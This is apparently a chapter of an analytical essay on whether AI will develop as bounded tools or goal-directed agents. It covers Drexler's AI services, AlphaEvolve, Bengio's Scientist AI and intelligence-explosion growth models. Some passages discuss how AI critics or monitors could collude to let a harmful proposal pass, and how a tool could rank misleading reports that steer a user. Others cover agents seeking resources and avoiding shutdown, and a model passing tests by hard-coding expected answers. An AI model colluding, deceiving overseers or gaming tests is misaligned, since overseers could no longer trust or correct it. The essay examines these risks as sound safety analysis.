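Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the issue in a written conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky saw the danger in any process that searches for inputs whose predicted results score highly, whether or not the process ends in an action. As an analogy, he said that a system that has learned to drive red cars very well is close to one that can drive blue cars, even if it has never driven one. Ngo replied that evolution shaped human minds for survival and competition, so a system trained mainly on science might understand the world better than people do while being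 much less of an agent.

Yudkowsky agreed it was plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. He expected an AI that does science to be harder to make safe, because science involves hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for actions with informative consequences.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* restates Yudkowsky's view in a partly fictional dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The dialogue starts from a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The Wentworth character argues that most workable plans would involve gathering resources, usually in ways that are bad for people. This would be true of the list itself, before any agent had picked a plan.

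Ngo responded that one could make the same argument about winning a game of chess or taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and conceded for the sake of argument that it holds for taking over the galaxy. Someone therefore has to explain whether it holds for curing cancer, and why. One commenter suggested that tasks are safer when they are easier and more isolated from the real world.

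Isolation seems to explain the chess case well. A chess program searches only legal moves, so it cannot find a plan to bribe its opponent, however deep the search. If this explanation is right, the range of actions a search covers matters at least as much as who carries out the result. Real systems also don't pick at random from all the plans that would work. When a language model suggests cancer research, its suggestions resemble what oncologists have written, though that resemblance would probably weaken if developers trained the model heavily on results alone.

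### Ranking plans and ranking reports

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a tool's safety depends almost entirely on how it summarises its plans. A real plan would be a long list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or sending a certain email, and would rarely include an explicit step like "kill all humans". The user would rely on the tool to explain where the steps led. Armstrong feared that a tool would favour plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late, since a plan abandoned halfway achieves nothing.

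Whether this follows depends on what the program ranks. Suppose a hospital manager asks for a way to shorten waiting times, and the program considers three reports:

| Report | Reduction if the manager carries out the plan | Chance that the manager does so | Expected reduction from giving the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn away half the patients" | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| The same plan, described as "stricter appointment rules" | 60% | 80% | 48% |
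| "Change the staff rota" | 20% | 90% | 18% |

A program that ranks plans by what they would achieve puts turning patients away at the top, which is a poor answer but harmless, because the manager immediately rejects it. A program that ranks reports by what will happen after the manager reads them picks the misleading description. This makes it an agent that acts through the manager, even though it only displays text.

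Armstrong's argument does not apply to the program Karnofsky described, which ranks plans and writes its summary in a separate step. Ranking and summarizing are harder to separate in a modern language model. When developers train a model on users' ratings, they reward its reports for their effect on readers, whether or not they mean to.

Armstrong later made a different argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). The best plan uses all the user's resources, including the AI. For almost any goal, a clever enough tool should therefore find that the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which might just ensure that the user keeps coming back for advice and always follows it.

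In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that a request can include a stopping point, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping. Armstrong answered that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest one that turns it into an agent. That is correct, but it doesn't apply to every tool. A route planner only chooses among roads, so it can't suggest becoming an agent, but a general adviser can, and by the user's standards that might be good advice. If someone asks for the best way to run a warehouse around the clock, letting software run it is a sensible answer. The argument gives a reason to expect such advice, but a person still has to act on it. Companies have since built agents without needing a tool to suggest it.

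### Why users prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence. The economic argument is that agents are worth more to their users than tools are. Customers would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent directions, and a trading firm would rather have a system that makes profitable trades than one that offers tips, which expire in microseconds.

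People also slow things down. Under Amdahl's law, if one step takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

The supervisor may not improve the results either. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess favours the machine, though, because winning is clearly defined. A person who checks a proposed medical treatment may know about harms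 that the program's score leaves out.

This argument predicts what companies will build and customers will buy. It holds even if agents are no more intelligent than tools, since an agent of equal ability would still save its owner labour. It matters for the speed of AI progress mainly where work at an AI laboratory has to wait for a human researcher.

Suppose an experiment takes eight hours of machine time and two hours of a researcher's time. If the machine's part becomes a hundred times faster, the experiment takes 2.08 hours, a little under five times as fast as before. If the researcher reviews only every tenth experiment, the average falls to 0.28 hours, about 36 times as fast as at the start. A laboratory could therefore speed up a great deal while people still checked a sample of the work, provided these checks caught the mistakes that mattered.

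### Why choosing makes a system more capable

Gwern argues that systems which can choose their own computations, data and experiments become better at understanding things as well as at acting. This bears directly on the speed of progress. A neural network that decides which parts of an image to examine closely makes fewer mistakes for the same amount of computing. One that picks its own training examples can skip those it would learn nothing more from. A system can also choose how long to think about a question, how to design the next network and which experiment to run next.

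Deciding what data to collect as results come in also makes statistical studies more efficient. Researchers who check a medical trial's results along the way can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. Researchers comparing several options learn more if they concentrate on those that are unexpectedly hard to measure. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

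Gwern's argument that choosing actions is useful is convincing, but it uses a broad notion of agency. A network that decides where to look in a photograph chooses an action to produce a better caption, and it has nothing left to pursue once the caption is done. None of Gwern's examples needs a goal that lasts for months or extends across tasks, which step 3 of the argument for misalignment requires.

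A small amount of choice may also bring most of the benefit. Gwern cites a result about queues. If customers join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues instead of a single random one, the longest expected delay falls dramatically, while a third or fourth option adds little. It is unclear whether choices in AI research follow the same pattern, but if they do, a system with few options could learn nearly as fast as one with many.

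### How the forecasts turned out

The dispute was still unsettled after about ten years. In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* collected opposing answers. One respondent thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models were much more general than supporters of tools had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". Another thought AI was clearly heading towards agents, and promised to admit a serious error if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete in five years.

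This happened in less than the five years that respondent allowed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists statements AI companies made in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the first AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Microsoft built its developer conference around an "age of AI agents". In July, two OpenAI researchers announced that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. By late 2026, agents were ordinary products, and AI companies were using them for part of their own research.

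Karnofsky was therefore wrong that tool AI would be the default, and the economic argument for agents predicted the market well. His more modest claim, that AI can be extremely useful without acting freely in the world, has held up better. AlphaFold still only predicts molecular structures, and some systems that speed up AI research are also bounded searches.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs by trial and selection, and it works like this:

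1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that scores each new version.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the best earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini language models propose changes. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
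5. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

Google used AlphaEvolve on its own AI infrastructure. According to the company, AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that runs transformer models by up to 32.5 per cent, and simplified a circuit for a future AI chip. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

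This is recursive improvement, because a system built on Gemini made Gemini cheaper to train. No part of the process needed a lasting goal. AlphaEvolve searches for a high score on one problem until the engineers stop it. It also isn't a single unified system, since the work is divided among language models, a database, an evaluator and the engineers who choose the problem and decide whether to use the answer.

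Google calls AlphaEvolve a "coding agent", though this is a loose use of the word. It isn't quite a tool in Karnofsky's sense either, because it runs thousands of test programs without asking anyone. It has the freedom to experiment that Gwern says makes AI systems more capable, but only inside the evaluator. This suits problems that a computer can score automatically, including a good deal of AI engineering, but not questions such as which research direction to pursue.

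The figures also show why one such tool does not produce a fast takeoff. Making the code 23 per cent faster saved only 1 per cent of the training time, so that code must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the total. Even if engineers found another 1 per cent saving every month, training would be only about 11 per cent shorter after a year. In its paper, Google describes the gains as moderate and says that feedback from one version to the next takes months. A fast takeoff by this route would need many such tools, larger gains, or tools that also improved the search for ideas. Drexler's AI services extend the same approach to the whole of AI research, using many bounded systems.

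The main weakness of a bounded search is that its score can reward the wrong result. Yudkowsky and Soares's website describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. AlphaEvolve could exploit a poorly designed evaluator in the same way. The result would be a bad program, which engineers have a fair chance of catching before they use it. A bad program that passed their checks could still cause an accident, but it would not plan any further action.

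### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove agency from AI while keeping its scientific benefits. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it. Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give answers as probabilities.

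When several theories fit the data, the system would weigh them all instead of settling on one. Suppose a theory with a weight of 70 per cent gives a new drug combination a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and a rival with a weight of 30 per cent gives it a 40 per cent chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40, or 12.7 per cent. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1 per cent and dangerously understate the risk.

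The design also treats human writing as evidence. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as a person would, and may pick up human aims and tricks. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why somebody wrote the text. If a manufacturer says a product is safe, one explanation is that it is safe, and another is that the manufacturer wants to sell it.

A Scientist AI is less goal-directed than Karnofsky's tool, which still searches for the action that scores highest, whereas a Scientist AI estimates what is true. In principle, a question has one correct probability given a body of data, which leaves no room to prefer an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to speed up research, including research on safe AI. They also want it to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

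A determined user could get around this design by asking the system which action would be most likely to achieve some aim, carrying it out, describing the result and asking again. This loop would be an agent even though the system alone is not, so the builders would also have to control who uses the system and how.

Nobody can compute exact probabilities over all possible theories, so a real system would have to approximate them with trained neural networks, which might learn the behaviour that the design is supposed to exclude. Forecasts can also make themselves true. For example, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money. A system trained for accuracy on such events could come to favour predictions that bring themselves about. One remedy is to have it predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

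Gwern's argument about intelligence also applies here, since a system that only studies the data it receives will learn more slowly than one that chooses its experiments. A Scientist AI could estimate which experiment would be most informative and leave people to run it. That would keep much of the advantage of choosing experiments, but it would bring back the delay of waiting for people to act.

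In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the design. The original paper is a research plan and contains no measurements of how fast a Scientist AI would do research compared with agents. A Scientist AI may be easier to use as a guard than as a researcher, because a guard has to judge proposed actions reliably but doesn't have to make discoveries faster than the agents it checks.

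## Comprehensive AI services: progress through automated research

AlphaEvolve improves one piece of AI engineering at a time. Six years before Google introduced it, Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that bounded systems could take over AI research as a whole, and that progress could then become explosively fast with no agent in charge. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and the institute published it in January 2019. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) points out that Drexler's preference for an industry that builds AI systems over a single system that rebuilds itself parallels his earlier work in nanotechnology, where he had come to favour manufacturing with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves.

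An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user and has no aims beyond it. A service can know a lot and still do only one thing. In Drexler's favourite example, an excellent translator might need to know a great deal of psychology, history and geophysics, but its task is finished once it has translated the text. Services are "comprehensive" when together they cover every task people might want done, including building new services. If no service designs bridges, someone can ask the service-building services for one that does. The collection therefore has general intelligence, even though no single service does.

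### How research speeds up without self-modification

Drexler's central argument is that if advances in AI will let people automate and speed up any human task, they will also let people speed up the parts of AI research they still do themselves, since those are human tasks too. Faster research will then bring the next advances sooner.

Drexler expected some parts of AI research to be harder to automate. In 2019, programs could already search for better neural network designs, but people had to decide what kinds of design to search through. He thought fundamental innovations would also need human insight for some time. Automating the routine work would still help a lot, since much of AI research consists of trying combinations of small ideas.

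One cycle might begin in a laboratory that wastes computing power on training networks that turn out badly. Its engineers want a program to predict a network's final quality from its first hour of training.

1. *Proposing architectures.* A search service suggests fifty designs for the predictor.
2. *Generating data.* Another service collects the records of past training runs and orders a few hundred new runs where the records are thin.
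3. *Training.* A training service trains all fifty candidates and keeps the best five.
4. *Testing.* A test service tries those five on runs they have not seen, while a critic service looks for networks that would fool them.
5. *Deploying.* The engineers approve one predictor, and a deployment service installs it as a fixed piece of software. A monitoring service records its mistakes for use in the next version.

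The laboratory benefits when it next designs a network. Suppose it has 100 candidates and each takes 100 hours to train fully. Training them all, as it did before, would take 10,000 hours. Now it trains each candidate for one hour, uses the predictor to choose the ten most promising, and trains only those in full. This takes about 1,100 hours, roughly a ninth of the time. If the laboratory uses the time saved to develop a better search service, the next cycle will be faster still.

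No program in this example rewrote its own code. The search service is the same program as before, with a new tool. Drexler observes that drawing a boundary around the whole laboratory and saying that it improved itself does not make its contents any simpler. An agent that did all this internally would need the same search, data, training and testing.

He also gives a practical reason to keep improvement separate from use, with self-driving cars as the example. Each car runs fixed software, while the company collects experience from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it out. A fleet of 100,000 cars gathers experience 100,000 times as fast as one car and spreads the cost of training over all of them, so a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. An advanced AI could be improved in the same way, rather than learning on the job as people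 do.

Drexler accepts that this process could lead to an intelligence explosion. He cites Good's argument, says that the mechanisms are already operating, and sees no obvious limit to the pace. He denies only that an agent has to drive it. He thought the focus on agents had made people complacent, because those who did not expect a self-improving agent soon could conclude that very fast progress was far away. If he was right, familiar dangers such as accidents, crime and destabilising weapons could arrive sooner than people expected.

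Drexler's model also allows one project to take the lead. Automated research could involve many developers or few, and he says that accelerating progress could strongly concentrate capabilities. A company's services might therefore pull as far ahead as Yudkowsky's seed AI. Step 2 of the argument for misalignment would then still hold in an altered form, with a company in the lead instead of an agent. The size of its lead would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next, as it does for a single machine.

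### Why no agent has to be in charge

Section 10 of Drexler's report argues that AI research can advance without relying on agents, though it may produce them. Devising training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips are loosely connected tasks, and none of them needs a system that can do everything.

In section 11 he adds that, in the usual story of a runaway agent, the system becomes good at designing AI before it becomes good at seizing power. For a while, its developers would have an excellent AI designer that is not yet dangerous, and they could use it to speed up ordinary research. They would have little reason to seal it in a box and let it redesign itself. This is a good argument that fast progress does not require a self-modifying agent. It gives less reason to think developers will avoid building one, since handing a whole project to a single system might save them a lot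 of work.

Drexler argues in Section 12 that general agents would add no compelling value, because buyers want particular services, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and no such service needs every ability. This is largely compatible with Gwern's argument that agents are worth more to their users than tools, since Drexler counts many agents as services. A self-driving taxi, for example, acts in the world and adjusts to traffic, but its task ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler sees little use for an agent that keeps modifying itself and pursues open-ended goals. He still thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of doing so.

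In section 6, Drexler argues that a system of rational AI agents need not behave like one big agent that maximises a single utility function, though safety researchers had often assumed it would. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions barely constrain a single service, because a system that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices, however intelligent it is. A group whose members all meet the conditions need not meet them itself. There is no standard way to add up the members' utilities, and agents that each do the best they can for themselves may reach a result that is worse for all of them.

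An outsider can also deal with the members of a group separately, which would be impossible if the group were a single agent. For example, a client who distrusts one system's proposal can show it to a competitor or ask a critic to find its faults.

All this refutes the claim that a system of services *must* act as one agent, but a particular system still could. A company can pursue profit for decades even though it has auditors, rival departments and lawyers who block proposals. Drexler accepts that people could combine services to produce any kind of agent.

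### Bounded goals and unbounded plans

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Writers usually cite it to show that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals. In section 19, Drexler points out that such a system could also have small goals, such as translating one sentence. A translation system that stopped to acquire more computers would finish late, so developers who train it for speed and economy will train it not to do this. He compares this to the design of a racing car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers because its designers have removed everything that does not make it faster.

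A goal needs limits on time and resources as well as on subject. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be a reason to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Limiting the program to three minutes on one computer to choose a move removes that reason.

A bounded planner can still write a dangerous plan. When Rohin Shah discussed the report with other researchers, he described two services that together handle a long task, one that thinks for an hour and writes a plan and another that carries out the next step. He first suggested that this combination would have no instrumental subgoals. Wei Dai asked what would stop the planner from writing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded the point, but thought the problem would be easier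 to deal with because the subgoals would be in a plan that people could inspect. That depends on whether people could understand the plan, which was also disputed in the debate about tool AI.

Drexler expects the subgoals to reappear in the system as a whole. Useful software survives, revenue from services can pay for more computers, and competition leads to better technology. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word biologists use for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He thinks they don't imply a will, just as the growth of the world economy doesn't.

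That seems right, but a tendency that no one intends can still do harm. For example, AI services might use more and more land and electricity because the companies that expanded fastest drove out the others. This would be a structural cause of catastrophe, and giving every service the goal its developers intended would not prevent it.

### When separate systems collude

Section 20 answers a common objection to using AI systems to check each other, which is that clever systems would conspire against their users. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

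| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| Some can succeed without the rest | One defector can ruin the plan |
| They have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposed objectives |
| They decide repeatedly and can see each other's actions | Each decides once and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their shared situation |

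Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that hinder collusion between AI systems anyway. A laboratory that wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose them and several others criticise them. It can also start each system afresh for every question, so none remembers earlier cases.

The value of this arrangement depends heavily on how different the systems are. Suppose a harmful proposal passes only if all ten critics fail to object, and each has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the proposal passes about once in a thousand times. If the critics are ten instances of one model with the same blind spot, it passes half the time. Similarity could also make deliberate collusion easier, since systems with the same training may be better at predicting each other.

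Drexler's conclusion is therefore reasonable for systems that engineers have built to be different and kept apart. It is much less reassuring about many instances of one model that share messages and notes. In the Hugging Face incident, separate agents did act together.

### The dangers Drexler accepts

Drexler warns in Section 14 that AI services could help criminals and hostile states, disrupt employment and privacy, and make products so addictive that people welcome the harm. The services could also help someone build the kind of agent that Bostrom feared.

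Elsewhere in the report, he imagines someone giving a learning system free access to the internet and telling it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The danger begins with a person's choice of goal, so it could count as misuse or recklessness. But once running, the system would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown as any other agent with an open-ended goal.

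Agent-like behaviour could also emerge without anyone intending it. Drexler sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and notes that evolution produced powerful agents from ancestors with much simpler minds. Services that work closely together might likewise start to act as an agent. He expects developers to see many small, harmless cases first and learn from them which arrangements to avoid. That is plausible if progress is gradual, but in a fast takeoff only weeks might separate a small failure from a large one, which is the problem in step 1 of the argument for misalignment.

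Drexler's case that the world could contain dangerous agents built on purpose depends on services arriving first. Defenders would use very capable services to strengthen security before such an agent appeared. Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time to prepare, since someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans as soon as both existed. The main answer in Drexler's report is that general agents would require conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of existing methods. Language models later made that answer much less convincing.

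### Can bounded services match a general agent?

Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His doubts were about what would happen after that. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

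Ngo used his own critique as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

A system that could do this might still have separate parts, but training would determine what each part did, and people might not be able to tell what that was. Calling these parts services would not make the system safer, just as calling each lobe of the human brain a service would not make a person safer. Ngo also observed that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly.

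Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo pictured an "overseer" that understands the world broadly, assigns work to the other services and carries out complicated plans, however long they take. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. He expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

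Drexler's main reply to such arguments is that an agent also has to combine its abilities. If it can use chemistry and planning together, it must contain some mechanism that connects them, and engineers could use a similar mechanism to connect separate services. In an exchange with Shah, he added that few tasks need direct links between, say, organic chemistry, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. Shah suspected that the links seem sparse only because human minds are limited.

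Shah based his own doubts on the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, engineers had built systems out of separate stages, but then single networks trained from input to output did better. He later refined this view, predicting that structured systems do better while data and computing power are scarce, and that single trained systems overtake them once there is enough of both. Harder tasks need more data and computing power, so as single systems take over existing tasks, structured systems move on to harder ones. For instance, a company might need five connected systems to process an insurance claim this year. Next year it might need only one for that, and use five to run the whole claims department.

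If Shah is right, the most advanced work at any given time will tend to involve systems of many parts, at least until AI reaches roughly human level, where his prediction stops. But each part will keep getting broader. That would support Drexler's view that the lead doesn't require a single system, and Ngo's view that the parts won't stay narrow.

In section 17, Drexler asked how anyone could train one system for everything. Training needs a measure of success, and it is hard to think of one that covers driving, conversation and AI research. Language models provided much of the answer, because learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text taught them a very wide range of skills, which developers could then sharpen with more specific training.

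A related objection is that one general learning algorithm would displace many services. Shah thought that anyone who found such an algorithm early would probably build an agent with it, because services would not yet have captured most of the economic benefits. Another participant in the discussion replied that developers could use the algorithm inside each service, making the service better at its task without making it more of an agent. The history of language models partly supports both views. They did replace many separate systems, and the early ones had broad abilities without lasting goals, but companies then trained them to act as agents because customers wanted agents.

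### People in charge of the system

Ngo and Drexler also disagreed about how long people would keep making the important decisions. Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company's AI systems would then merge into a single system that makes the decisions, perhaps instructed to maximise shareholder value.

Drexler distinguishes between tactics and strategy. People will hand over tactical decisions, such as those involved in flying a drone or trading shares, because a system has to make them faster than any person can. People can keep making strategic decisions, because there is usually time to compare options, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. Senior people will also want to keep their authority. Even so, according to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a merged system with an unbounded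 goal would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

In a later exchange, Ngo said that a person who merely approves an AI's decisions is like a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. Shah thought such checks could still be worthwhile, comparing them to the way he follows Google Maps but watches for closed roads. This comparison works for errors that a person can see, but less well for a five-year business plan whose faults may not show until the fourth year.

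### Alexander's review

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) explains Drexler's idea with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Evolution also had to fit writing, invention and planning into one mind, and engineers may be able to separate those too.

Alexander still worried that some problems, such as defence against a nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from, so an AI might need common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge can still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether training in simulated worlds would produce agents more easily than services, and whether good thinking requires a system to choose what to read or examine next, which is close to Gwern's argument. He expected that there would eventually be pressure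 to build agents because services would be less effective, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

Alexander was right about the pressure to build agents, but he played down the most radical part of Drexler's report. He wrote that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. Drexler, however, saw nearly complete automation as the natural result of taking advanced AI seriously, and AI companies have since moved steadily toward it.

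### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Drexler had not anticipated such models, but when he reviewed his arguments in 2023, he thought his general account of AI development had held up well. Developers were using language models to generate training data and to give feedback on other models' answers, and none of this required a system to modify itself. He also found that general ability makes specialisation easier, because a developer can turn one broad model into a translator or a medical adviser with instructions or a little extra training.

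He also made some large concessions. The breadth of a single language model significantly weakened his claim that general agents would be more complex than services, though he did not think this decisive. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had supposed, and he thought people would probably build them. A language model can also play many characters, including an AI that wants to conquer the world, and it might act dangerously because of that role even if it had no goal that made the action rational. He acknowledged, too, that competition between AI systems works a little like natural selection and can favour agent-like tendencies.

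*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) returned to the contrast between AI and biological evolution. Drexler develops it in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay that draws together two years of his writing. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation came to shape everything about the animals that survived. But developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. A model can therefore reason about its own survival, or pursue a goal while it works, without survival or that goal organising its behaviour. Drexler admits that the earlier essay's title leaves out important qualifiers.

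The contrast is useful, but it may not hold for agents that work on long projects. If Soares is right about the nine-month chip project, training for task performance could produce some of the persistence that evolution produced in animals. Drexler's own remark about competition favouring agent-like tendencies also suggests this. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he accepts that systems persistently pursuing unbounded goals would seek resources and try to preserve themselves. But he claims that high capability does not require such goals, and that designers can avoid them.

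He suggests that designers organise AI systems the way institutions organise large projects. Competing models would write plans, and people would choose between them with the help of AI advisers. Specialised systems, each with a set budget and powers, would then carry out limited pieces of the work while others monitored the results. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no one person understood every part of the project.

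A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, complained that Drexler's recent writing is mostly vague metaphor and explains no mechanisms. The complaint would be unfair to the 2019 report, which explains how automated research would work task by task. It applies more to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which describes a sensible way to organise AI systems but says little about why a company would stick to it if a competitor got faster results by giving its agents more freedom.

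### How the 2019 predictions turned out

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that AI has developed in the direction he expected. Compound systems, which combine several models and other programs, have become dominant, and so has "orchestration", the work of coordinating them. That is a fair description of much current AI, but it leaves out some of what he got wrong:

| Expectation in 2019 | Situation by late 2026 | Result |
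|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research one task at a time, without a system that rewrites itself | AI companies use AI for a growing share of their research, and develop new models as separate products | Right so far |
| Systems of many parts do complex work | Developers often combine several models, tools and checking programs | Right |
| Most of the parts are specialists | A few general models fill many of the roles | Mostly wrong |
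| General agents offer buyers little extra value | Companies compete to sell general agents, mostly for bounded tasks | Wrong about demand for agents, but still open for the self-modifying kind |
| Very capable services arrive well before general agents | Companies offer both services and agents based on the same models | Mostly wrong |

Drexler's successful predictions support his claim that fast progress does not need one self-modifying agent, although measurements such as Anthropic's are needed to show how fast automated research goes. His mistakes matter more for safety. A company that uses instances of one model as planner, critic and overseer has the structure Drexler recommended but lacks the diversity that was supposed to prevent collusion.

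His comparison with racing cars also fits these systems poorly. In 2019 a translation program could not plan a route or break into a computer, because nobody had trained it to do anything but translate. A general model told to translate may be able to do all three. Its task is limited by its instructions and the access its developers give it, both of which are much easier to change than a racing car's design.

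## AI-assisted research at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors, much as Drexler forecast in 2019. In November 2026 an outside evaluator estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This speedup could be a one-off gain, like one from hiring more staff, or the start of a takeoff in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. A simple growth model helps tell the two apart.

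### When progress speeds itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Further progress would have to come from software, which here covers network designs, training methods and data. Software efficiency is the amount of AI ability a company gets from a given amount of computing, so it doubles if a new training method produces an equally good model on half the chips.

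Better software means more and better automated researchers, who find further improvements faster. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if all the research done so far adds up to 1,000 researcher-years and another 1,000 would double software efficiency once, r is 1. If they would double it twice, r is 2.

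Now let AI systems do the research. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, who do twice as much work each month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. Here is how ten doublings would go if the first took six months:

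| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | about 3 weeks | about 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 7 years | about 27 years |

At r = 1.5, the last seven doublings together take less than a year and make software 128 times as efficient. At r = 0.7, AI still does all the research, but progress slows down.

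Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more cautious, because its estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1 and are based on poor data. For language models, it measures research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from the rest of AI. If the omitted research grew faster than the counted research, the true r is lower than the estimate.

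The need for computing power to test ideas could also slow the process. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that much depends on whether research labour and computing power are "gross complements", meaning that a large increase in one achieves little without an increase in the other. A laboratory that can run only a hundred experiments a week may gain very little from its ten-thousandth automated researcher. Training time is another limit, since a new generation of models cannot arrive every three weeks if a model takes three months to train.

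Eth and Davidson answer that better software reduces the computing that experiments need and shortens training runs, so both limits could loosen as progress continues. That is plausible, but if new software halves the computing that a model needs, a company must choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a note on the economics of recursive improvement in July 2026. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, estimates about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of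 fitting in more than ten.

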